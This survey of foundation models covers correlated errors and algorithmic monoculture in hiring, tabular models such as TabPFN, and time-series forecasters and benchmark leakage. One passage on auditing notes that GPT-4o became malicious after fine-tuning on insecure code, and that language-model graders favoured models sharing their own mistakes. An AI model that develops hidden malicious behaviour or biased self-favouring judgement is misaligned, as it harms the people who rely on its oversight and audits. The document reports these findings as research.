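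On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement between two models was about seven percentage points higher if they came from the same company and about eight points higher if they shared an architecture. But some models agreed without any obvious connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

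A natural objection is that accurate models agree because they are right. That can't explain these figures, which include only questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. (Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time.)

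Models may choose the same wrong answer because the answer key is wrong or one wrong option is especially tempting, and this weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test. Flawed questions probably account for a larger share of better models' recorded errors, because those models make fewer real errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. This should remove much of the effect of bad questions.

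Kim and colleagues also simulated what such agreement would mean for job applicants. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants whose CVs its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If every firm had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, it was about 20%, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

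### The hiring study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deployed hiring systems, covers employers that shared a vendor, not a foundation model. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database.

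These classifiers had no broad pretraining and served one narrow purpose, so they were not foundation models, but they shared a method, most of their games and a source of training data. Forty-two were used by more than one employer, but very few applicants were assessed by the same classifier at two employers.

On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because employers rarely considered such applicants further. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten (about 20 of 522 people). If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but the study's own baseline, which uses each position's rejection rate, was also lower than the observed rate for every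 number of applications.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. With four applications, for example, the rate was 28.9%, against an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in their own data may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening.

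This comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would agree to some extent, and the pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability. The company also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against an applicant at several employers. A single exam used by many employers would have the same effect, even if each employer judged the results independently.

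Some evidence suggests that the people rejected everywhere were not simply unsuitable for any job. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other classifiers. This produced results for 939 people and 495 classifiers, and every person was recommended by at least 52 of the classifiers. But someone who applied only for plausible positions would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

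The study is good evidence that people who rely on one vendor tend to get similar results from different employers. It applies to foundation models only by analogy. Vendors are now building hiring tools with language models and agents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which announced the study's findings on 26 May. The simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to that situation, but it involved no real employers.

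### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion rests on confusing screening with employment. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A shared ranking also doesn't mean that a candidate rejected by one employer will be rejected by all, because the runner-up for one job can be first in line for the next.

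Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this. When each of 30 firms had one job to fill from 60 applicants, a shared model led to better matches for the applicants who were hired, because the most popular candidates could choose among several offers. The firms did worse, since a shared model was the least likely to get the best applicants hired. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had predicted this risk for employers in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The firms did best with the latest models from different companies, so accuracy mattered as well as variety.

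The argument about fixed numbers holds for jobs but not for many other uses of foundation models. There is no fixed limit on how many people a voice assistant can understand or how many patients can receive a correct diagnosis, so if three systems fail the same person, nobody else benefits.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when everyone uses one algorithm. The pymetrics data show a limit to this. American regulators look for positions where one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions together, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes easily. When the researchers checked positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black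 applicants. (Stanford's announcement gives this as the share of applicants, which was actually 31%.)

A single audit is enough only if everyone uses the same model in the same way. An audit of a foundation model can find defects that its adapted versions may inherit, but not those that adaptation introduces, such as the malicious behaviour that GPT-4o acquired from fine-tuning on insecure code. A language model used as an auditor may also not be independent of the model it audits. Goel and colleagues had models mark one another's answers without an answer key, and found that the markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

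## Prediction from tables with models trained on synthetic data

The film website also keeps a table of its subscribers, with one row per person and columns for age, months of subscription and number of films rated. The task is to predict one more column, whether the person will cancel. Hospitals, banks and laboratories make many predictions of this kind, but for a long time pretraining hardly helped with them. A language model can reuse what it learned about the word "dreadful" because it means much the same in every document, but the number 12 might be months in the website's table, a blood count in a hospital's and a temperature in a laboratory's. Columns also differ in scale and type, and many have missing values.

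For about twenty years, gradient-boosted decision trees were usually the best method for prediction from tables. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether someone subscribed less than three months ago. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost handle mixed column types well, but they learn each table from scratch, and most tables are small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, report that 76% of the datasets on the public repository OpenML had fewer than 10,000 rows. Their model, TabPFN, transfers a general procedure for predicting one column from others, rather than knowledge about any particular column.

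### How TabPFN works

TabPFN learns this procedure from artificial tables. A program first picks a table's size and difficulty at random, then draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each point i in the graph gets a value

z_i = f_i(values of its direct causes, ε_i),

where f_i is a randomly chosen function and ε_i is random noise. A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. Some of the functions are small neural networks, some are decision trees, and some turn numbers into categories.

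Suppose the graph has four points. A is pure noise, B is A² plus a little noise, C is 1 if B is greater than 1 and otherwise 0, and D is 3 − B plus a little noise. The program might choose A and D as the visible columns and C as the label, and leave B out of the table altogether:

| A | D | Label (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| −1.4 | 1.0 | hidden |

A real training table has far more rows, and the program may also delete some values or distort some columns so that the model learns to handle such flaws. The program hides the labels of some rows, and a transformer predicts them from the rest of the table. The training procedure adjusts the transformer's weights, then moves on to a new table with a new graph. Hollmann and colleagues used about 100 million tables, and training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

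The website can then put its whole table into the input, with labels for past subscribers and none for current ones. The model makes all the predictions in one pass, without changing its weights. This is in-context learning with rows as the examples. Researchers also call it zero-shot, although the input may contain thousands of labels.

The 2025 version of TabPFN keeps a separate representation for each cell. In every layer, a cell takes in information from the other cells in its row and then from those in its column, so the model ignores the order of the rows and columns, which has no meaning in a table. Unlabelled rows can use information from labelled rows but not from each other.

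Training on artificial tables also avoids contamination, since no test table can be in the training data. Real data can still influence a model indirectly, because developers compare versions of it on real tables. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the 2025 TabPFN used 60 such validation datasets.

### Why the training approximates Bayesian prediction

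Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method behind TabPFN and explained what the training achieves. Let D be the labelled rows of an artificial table, x a row whose label is hidden, y that label, and q_θ(y | x, D) the probability that a network with weights θ gives to y. The training loss is

ℓ(θ) = the average of −ln q_θ(y | x, D) over tables drawn from the generator.

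Artificial tables that share the same labelled rows D and the same new row x can have different hidden labels because they come from different graphs. If the label is 1 in 70% of all such tables, the network minimises its average loss on them by predicting a probability of 0.7. The average loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9.

That 70% is also the Bayesian answer. The generator is a synthetic prior, because it determines how common each kind of table is before anyone has seen any data. The correct prediction under this prior, p(y | x, D), averages over every process that could have produced the table, weighting each by how well it fits the labelled rows. Xie and colleagues' formula for prompting averages over possible tasks in the same way.

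For each x and D, the average loss equals the uncertainty in p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are identical. Training can't change the uncertainty in p, so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p. The network can do this without listing the possible processes or calculating their probabilities.

The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training gets close to the minimum. Müller and colleagues checked this on Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions for which the exact Bayesian answer can be calculated, and found the network's predictions almost indistinguishable from it. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match on another statistical problem. Both tests used data from the training distribution. If real tables come from processes that the generator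 rarely or never produces, the result does not guarantee good predictions.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) tested the first TabPFN on simulated data with a wave-shaped relation between columns and label. As the number of labelled rows grew, the predictions depended less on which rows were in the sample. But their systematic error stopped falling at about 1,000 rows and never disappeared, so more data could not fully correct the model's prior assumptions.

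### Results and size limits

Hollmann and colleagues tested the 2025 TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For classification they used ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (such as a subscriber who cancels) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and did better than every conventional method, even when those methods were tuned for four hours. Its normalised score was 0.939 without tuning, against 0.752 for untuned CatBoost. The normalisation gives the best method on each dataset a 1 and the worst a 0, so a large difference in these scores can come from a small one in ROC-AUC. But once fitted to 10,000 labelled rows with 10 columns, CatBoost made a single prediction in 0.0002 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for TabPFN.

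Later versions accept much larger tables. Prior Labs, a company where several of TabPFN's developers work, gives these limits:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
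| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) originally gave a limit of 50,000 rows. TabPFN-3 can't handle its maximum number of rows and its maximum number of columns at once. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* documentation gives the limits as either a million rows with 200 columns or 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns.

TabPFN's competitors are also trained on synthetic tables. Qu and colleagues, mostly at the French institute INRIA, trained TabICLv2 on about 35 million of them. It has 28 million parameters, and training one model took 24.5 days of computing on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. When they trained the same network on tables from an older generator, it did worse than its predecessor, TabICL. No other change they tested mattered as much, so the choice of generator seems to be at least as important as the network's design.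 They published their generator, but could not repeat the test with TabPFN's because it is not public. Google's TabFM, announced on 30 June in *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026), was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables.

Most published rankings come from the companies and groups that built the models. Qu and colleagues reported that TabICLv2, without tuning, beat a tuned TabPFN-2.5 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Prior Labs then put TabPFN-3 first on the same benchmark. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest model leads TabFM by 84 Elo points and takes a tenth of the time. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and on the usual scale an 84-point lead means winning about 62% of comparisons. Some of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs, so the benchmark isn't entirely independent either.

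The most informative comparison is *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which tested three foundation models and eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. It is not independent, because developers of both TabPFN and TabICLv2 co-wrote it, but its conclusions are unfavourable to their own models. Foundation models were clearly better on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional method on another fifth. They did relatively worse on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and on those where the test cases came from groups absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital or country. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 both accept a million rows, but on the 22 largest datasets they fell far behind the tuned conventional methods.

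TabPFN-3.5 narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Prior Labs itself reported that tuned conventional neural networks still led on large and grouped data. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks, but for some datasets it was given each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes. This may have corrected a disadvantage, because Purucker and colleagues had found that their preparation of grouped data worsened an earlier TabPFN's results.

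Outside users have had mixed results. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to predict three properties of explosives, including decomposition temperature, for which they had data on only 565 compounds. TabPFN beat tuned XGBoost and the best published models on all three. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found that older methods did as well as the foundation models. For a table of a few hundred or a few thousand rows, a foundation model is now a sensible first choice, but a hospital should still compare it with boosted trees on its own data.

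### Training on a single table

In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single table, whereas the developers above all assumed that a model needs a huge variety of them. The table was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a row for each image and a column for each pixel. The resulting model predicted Californian house prices well from labelled examples in its input.

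The training needed no labels from outside the table, because at each step the program chose one column at random as the target and some of the others as inputs. One step might involve predicting a pixel from a few hundred others. Shaheen and colleagues call each combination of target and inputs a task. A table with k columns has about k × 2^(k−1) tasks, which is 80 for five columns and over ten million for twenty.

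In a repeat of the experiment, a separate model was trained on each of 88 real tables, and all were tested on the same 107 tables, none of which had been used for training. The best models performed almost as well as a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Training tables that worked well for one test table generally worked well for the others. Training and testing on tables about the same subject, such as medicine, brought no advantage.

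The scores on the 72 classification tables varied widely:

| Training table | Rows | Columns | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges | 7,063 | 45 | 0.918 |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart monitoring) | 2,126 | 36 | 0.914 |
| Poker hands | 1,025,009 | 11 | 0.777 |
| IMDB drama | 120,919 | 1,002 | 0.684 |

The number of rows evidently mattered little, since 2,126 rows of heart data were much more useful than a million poker hands. To check this, Shaheen and colleagues removed parts of the Colleges table. The model still did nearly as well as a random forest when more than 70% of the rows were removed, but only as well as a simple linear model when about 70% of the columns were removed. Across the 88 tables, the number of columns was the best predictor of success, though the model did badly on the IMDB table, which had a thousand columns.

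Columns seem to matter because they provide tasks. In the most direct test, the researchers kept a table's rows and columns unchanged and limited the number of tasks the model could train on. With five tasks, the model did barely better than guessing. Performance then rose steadily up to tens of thousands of tasks for every table they tried. Raventós and colleagues had found a similar effect of task diversity in transformers trained on linear regression, but their new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the old ones, whereas house prices and pixels have no such common source.

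The quality of the tasks matters too. In a larger experiment with 1,732 real tables, removing columns that were mostly empty or nearly identical to others improved the results slightly. Keeping only tables with at least 30 columns made the results worse, so the narrower tables contributed something the wide ones lacked.

### Retrieval or Bayesian inference?

Shaheen and colleagues argue that these results contradict the Bayesian account of tabular models. On that account, a model does well because its prior covers the new task, but a prior made of relations between pixels does not cover house prices. They propose instead that the model learns to retrieve the labelled rows most relevant to the new one and combine their labels. This resembles the k-nearest-neighbours method, which takes a vote among the k most similar rows, except that the model learns what counts as similar. A good way of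 comparing rows could work equally well for digits and houses.

The contradiction is weaker than they suggest. Müller and colleagues' proof covers only tables that the training distribution could have produced, so success on house prices doesn't refute the proof, though the proof doesn't explain it. It is also unclear how far outside the distribution the housing table is. The model receives only numbers, with no indication of whether a column holds pixel values or incomes, and some relations between pixels may resemble relations between a house's features and its price.

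The two accounts are also compatible. In Gaussian process regression, the mean prediction is a weighted sum of the known labels, with weights that depend on how similar the rows are. Computing this sum is a form of retrieval and aggregation, and it is also exact Bayesian inference. Müller and colleagues' network imitated this inference almost perfectly. So evidence that a model compares rows and combines their labels can't by itself show that the model isn't Bayesian.

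Shaheen and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for retrieval. They first gave their 88 models test rows that were exact copies of labelled rows in the input, so that a model only had to find the copy. Accuracy on this test and accuracy on ordinary predictions had a correlation of 0.89. But some of the 88 models had learned almost nothing and would have failed any test, which makes a high correlation likely whatever the mechanism.

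In the second experiment, the researchers changed the network itself. A transformer normally compares rows using one set of weights to compute queries and another to compute keys. They forced the two sets to be the same, which makes the comparison symmetric, like a distance. This raised ROC-AUC by an average of 0.109 across three poor training tables, but made almost no difference with three good ones or with the full collection of tables. The result is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that a similarity rule is enough for the model to work. It doesn't show that the unrestricted model uses one, and the restricted network still has many layers that could compute other things.

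Strong models were more alike in which rows they attended to, with an average similarity of 0.50 between pairs of strong models and 0.29 between pairs of weak ones. Successful models therefore tend to find related solutions, as the retrieval account predicts, but they could also converge in this way if they used some other good general method.

Two further details make the retrieval account harder to assess. In the single-table experiments, the software could select similar rows before passing them to the transformer, so some of the retrieval was built in. Ordinary k-nearest neighbours also came last of 29 methods on the researchers' TabArena leaderboard, with an Elo rating of 583, compared with 1,323 for their best model. If these models work by retrieval, nearly all their advantage over k-nearest neighbours comes from how they judge relevance and combine labels, which the account leaves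 largely unspecified.

Shaheen and colleagues accept that models with broader training might perform approximate Bayesian inference, and that their findings may not extend to models trained only on synthetic tables. They also tested only networks that treat a row as a unit, whereas TabPFN has represented individual cells since 2025. The single-table results do show that a model does not need training tables on a similar subject to the new one. The Bayesian account still better describes what TabPFN is trained to do, and learned comparison between rows is a plausible explanation for why the trained model works on tables that the generator would never have produced.

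### When the labelled rows come from somewhere else

A model may handle unfamiliar tables well and still fail when the labelled rows differ from the rows it has to predict. This is the Malawi problem again, in which "out-of-distribution" refers to the task's own labelled data and not to the pretraining data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied it in July with nine models, including four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and TabFM. They used three datasets:

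- **Voting:** the models predicted whether Americans in the South had voted, from labelled examples in other regions.
- **Childhood Lead:** they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, with different levels of household poverty in the labelled and test data.
- **HELOC:** they predicted who would repay a home loan, when the share of people who repaid differed between the two sets.

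The researchers subtracted each model's ROC-AUC on the shifted cases from its ROC-AUC on cases like the labelled ones. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and a gap of 0.060 would lower a model's score from 0.80 to 0.74. They were largest for Childhood Lead and smallest for Voting, where TabFM and a model called LimiX are missing because they needed too much computation. Models that did better on ordinary cases generally did better on shifted ones too, as earlier research had found for conventional methods. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models have no inherent robustness to such shifts, but they didn't test conventional methods for comparison, so the study can't show whether boosted trees would have lost more or less. They also state that every model got worse on every dataset, but elsewhere describe a few negative gaps, which would mean slight improvements.

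Loza and colleagues' comparison of training data is unreliable. They put the TabPFN models and TabFM in a group pretrained on real data, and report that this group had the highest scores on shifted cases but no smaller gaps. But Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN's pretraining as synthetic, Prior Labs states that TabPFN-3 was "pretrained exclusively on synthetic data", and Kong and Das write the same of TabFM. Loza and colleagues' own description of TabFM also mentions synthetic training. The default TabPFN-2.5 classifier is a partial exception, since Prior Labs notes that it was later fine-tuned on real data. The comparison is therefore mostly between TabPFN and its rivals, and can't show whether real or synthetic tables produce a more robust model.

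### Do these models meet the 2021 definition?

Adaptability is the easiest of the Stanford definition's four elements to recognise here. The same weights can predict cancellations for the website and decomposition temperatures for a chemist when only the input changes. Hollmann and colleagues also used TabPFN to generate artificial rows and estimate how unusual a row is, and they fine-tuned it on related datasets. Other researchers have adapted it to time series and to databases of linked tables. Its range of uses is still much narrower than a language model's, since nearly all of them amount to predicting some values in a table from others.

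The training data are broad in that they cover many kinds of relation between columns, but they contain no facts about the world, so a model can't learn from them that nobody lives to 400. Whether the training counts as self-supervised depends on how strictly one reads the term. The generator, rather than a person, supplies every label, but the model trains on a designated label column, much as in ordinary supervised learning. The single-table models fit the term better, because any column can become the target.

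Scale is where these models least clearly fit the description of a foundation model. TabPFN-3.5 has about one eight-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, though it was trained on a hundred million tables, a large number by most standards. Modest results can take much less training. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes a small model that matched a random forest on cut-down versions of 38 TabArena datasets after training on 3,648 synthetic tables for 55 seconds on one graphics processor. With 256,000 tables and 71 minutes, its ROC-AUC reached about 0.82, close to the 0.829 that TabPFN-2.5 scored without its usual data preparation and averaging of several predictions.

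## Time-series forecasting without task-specific training

The film website also counts its visitors every day and wants to forecast the next two weeks. These counts form a time series, which is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals. The usual approach is to fit a separate model to each series. Exponential smoothing averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, ARIMA predicts from recent values and its recent forecast errors, and Theta combines smoothing with a straight-line trend. The seasonal naive forecast needs no fitting because it repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same day last week. A pretrained forecaster takes the website's past counts as input and predicts the next ones without any change to its weights.

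### Numbers as tokens

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but a measurement can take any value. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), a project at Amazon, dealt with this by rescaling the values and sorting them into bins.

Suppose a website had 80, 100, 120 and 100 visitors on four days. Chronos divides each count by the average, 100, and assigns the result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced points between −15 and 15. Two more tokens, for padding and for the end of a series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. Adjacent points are 30 × 100/4,093, or about 0.73, visitors apart, according to a formula in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025).

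| Visitors | Rescaled | Bin | Value the bin stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8 | 2157 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2184 | 100.0 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 2211 | 119.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2184 | 100.0 |

The model, usually a version of Google's T5 language model, gives every bin a probability for the fifth day. A program draws one bin at random according to these probabilities, perhaps 2225, which stands for 1.301 × 100, or about 130 visitors. It adds this token to the input, draws a bin for the sixth day, and so on. Ansari and colleagues repeated the whole forecast 20 times and used the median as the single prediction.

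Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for words, which ignores the distance between bins. If the right bin is 2225, the loss penalises probability placed on bin 2224 as much as probability placed on bin 3, so the model has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar numbers. Chronos also has a ceiling on its forecasts, so with an average of 100 visitors it can't forecast more than 1,500, however steep the trend.

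### Patches

Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) kept the values as numbers in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*. Their model at Google, TimesFM, cuts a series into patches of 32 consecutive values, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers like the one a Transformer uses for a word. From the patches so far, the model predicts the next 128 values. To forecast 256 days, it predicts the first 128, adds them to the input and predicts the rest. Predicting 32 values at a time would take eight rounds instead of two, giving errors more chances to build up. In tests of forecasts 512 time steps ahead, the error fell steadily as Das and colleagues increased the number of values predicted at once from 8 to 128.

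The two designs have since become more alike. Chronos-Bolt, a later version of Chronos, also uses patches and predicts a range of outcomes directly, according to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026). TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole period in one pass and can use related series, such as a shop's planned promotions (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026).

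### The training data

The original Chronos was trained on 28 public datasets containing about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations, covering subjects such as electricity use, weather and taxi rides. Ansari and colleagues considered this a small amount of data compared with the text available for language models. To add variety, they blended up to three real series into one and used synthetic data for a tenth of the training sequences.

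Wikipedia page views make up about 98% of the 380 billion data points collected for the first TimesFM. Their share of the training was lower, because a fifth of the examples came from synthetic series and the rest gave equal weight to hourly, daily, weekly and monthly data. Chronos's data also included page views, from 100,000 articles, but they were about 0.3% of its observations.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos on the final values of 15 datasets whose earlier values it had trained on, and on 27 datasets that were new to it. On the first group, the larger Chronos models beat every type of competing model. On the second, they beat the classical methods but only matched the best networks trained on each dataset. Training on earlier values may have helped Chronos on the first group, but the two groups also contained different kinds of series.

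### How test data leaks into training

Most forecasting benchmarks consist of public archives older than the models. A model could therefore score well because it has learned to forecast or because it saw the test data during training, a problem that also affects language models. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 models. Only 6% had never been used to train any of them. One collection of Australian electricity demand was a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM but pretraining data for two other models. Datasets also change names between archives, so one set of electricity records appears as "Electricity" in some and "ECL" in another.

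Removing the test series from the training data isn't enough to make a test fair, because other series from the same period may be correlated with it. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which metro data was used only for testing. The average error on metro journeys was 439 when the bus, road and train data used for training stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when that data continued through it.

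Meyer and colleagues then ran their own test, with a much weaker signal. They trained a small Transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the Covid crash of 2020. The average error to the start of May was about 217 points when the model was trained on index data up to December 2019, and about 190 when the data ran to December 2020. The model with the later data did better in eight of ten runs, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance. It may also have learned what crashes look like in general, and a test on an earlier crash would have helped to rule this out. The Madrid result is stronger, though nearly all the training series there were closely related to the metro.

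*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 96 public datasets, relies on developers, who must report whether their model trained on any part of a dataset at the same frequency. If it did, the benchmark replaces the model's result with the score of Chronos-Bolt. This affected 10% of the tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Salesforce's Moirai-2.0. Excluding the affected tasks for all models, and leaving out Moirai-2.0, did not change the ranking.

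If developers report honestly, these rules deal with copied datasets but not with correlated series. They also allow a model to train on the daily version of a dataset and be tested on the hourly version. Meyer and colleagues would count that as leakage, since both versions contain the same trends. They want every test observation to be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. Shchur and colleagues object that developers would have to wait months for results.

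On fev-bench, the pretrained models are much more accurate than classical methods. Chronos-2 had 35.5% lower error than a seasonal naive forecast, compared with 16.4% lower for a combination of classical methods. A forecaster built on TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables, had 29.8% lower error, so a model can do well on this benchmark without pretraining on real time series.

### A test on data from 2026

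*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, September 2026) reports a test of the kind Meyer and colleagues had asked for. Thirteen forecasting methods received data up to 1 January 2026 and predicted the next 14 days, 13 weeks, 8 months or 48 hours, depending on the series. Four were classical methods, three were models trained on each dataset, and six were pretrained models (three versions of Chronos, two of TimesFM, and Moirai-2.0). The test covered 1,500 series of Wikipedia page views, 300 of weather, 379 of air quality, 46 of Danish electricity and 29 of exchange rates.

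The study measures accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast / average of |y_t − y_(t−m)| over the past data,

where y_t is the value at time t and m is the length of a season, such as seven days. The denominator is the error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made in the past. The website's four counts change by 20 each day, so with m = 1 the denominator is 20. If the model forecasts 130 visitors and 120 come, the error is 10 and the MASE is 0.5. A MASE above 1 need not mean that a method did worse than the naive forecast over the test period, which may have been harder to predict than the past.

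The table shows the lowest average MASE in each category.

| Series | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
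| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi pick winners by average rank across series, because one unusual series can distort an average error. Pretrained models won the first five groups. Theta came first on electricity, but no pretrained model was significantly worse, so the result gives no evidence of an advantage. On exchange rates, the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, did not differ significantly.

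Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) state in *Foundation or Formula?* that every model they tested predates 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, so the release dates do not rule out data leakage as fully as they claim. They also report that the page views documented in TimesFM-3's training data end in November 2023, so it was probably not trained on the test data. Excluding it would change little, because TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, had a MASE of 1.089 on weekly page views, compared with 1.073 for TimesFM-3.

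### Familiarity with a kind of data

The largest gain was on weekly page views, where TimesFM-3's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute this to the Wikipedia data in TimesFM's training, after finding that the gains did not match either the strength of the seasonal pattern or the amount of irregularity in the series.

The 28% overstates what pretraining contributed. The gain over the best network trained on the same weekly page views was about 11%. The classical methods were also at a disadvantage because the researchers set the weekly season to m = 1, so these methods could not model a yearly cycle. The measure of seasonality used the same setting and could not have detected one either. Chronos-2 beat the best classical method by 26%, so the much larger amount of Wikipedia data used to train TimesFM can account for only a small part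 of its lead.

The better evidence comes from comparing the six pretrained models, which the researchers ranked on every series. On page views, the TimesFM models were on average 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places on everything else. Because all six forecast the same series, difficulty that affects every model equally can't explain this difference. The effect is small. If one picks a page-view series and one of the other series at random, TimesFM's lead is larger on the page views a little over 56% of the time.

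However, the comparison doesn't rule out that some series may suit one design better than another. Wikipedia page views jump when someone dies or a film comes out. Air quality is spiky too, while weather is smooth. In the published ranks among all thirteen methods, the TimesFM models averaged 0.4 places ahead of the Chronos models on air quality and 0.2 places behind on weather. On monthly page views, the TimesFM models led by only 0.3 places on average and Chronos-2 ranked slightly above both of them, although TimesFM's training data included monthly page views. A design that handles sudden jumps well would produce much the same pattern without any training on Wikipedia data.

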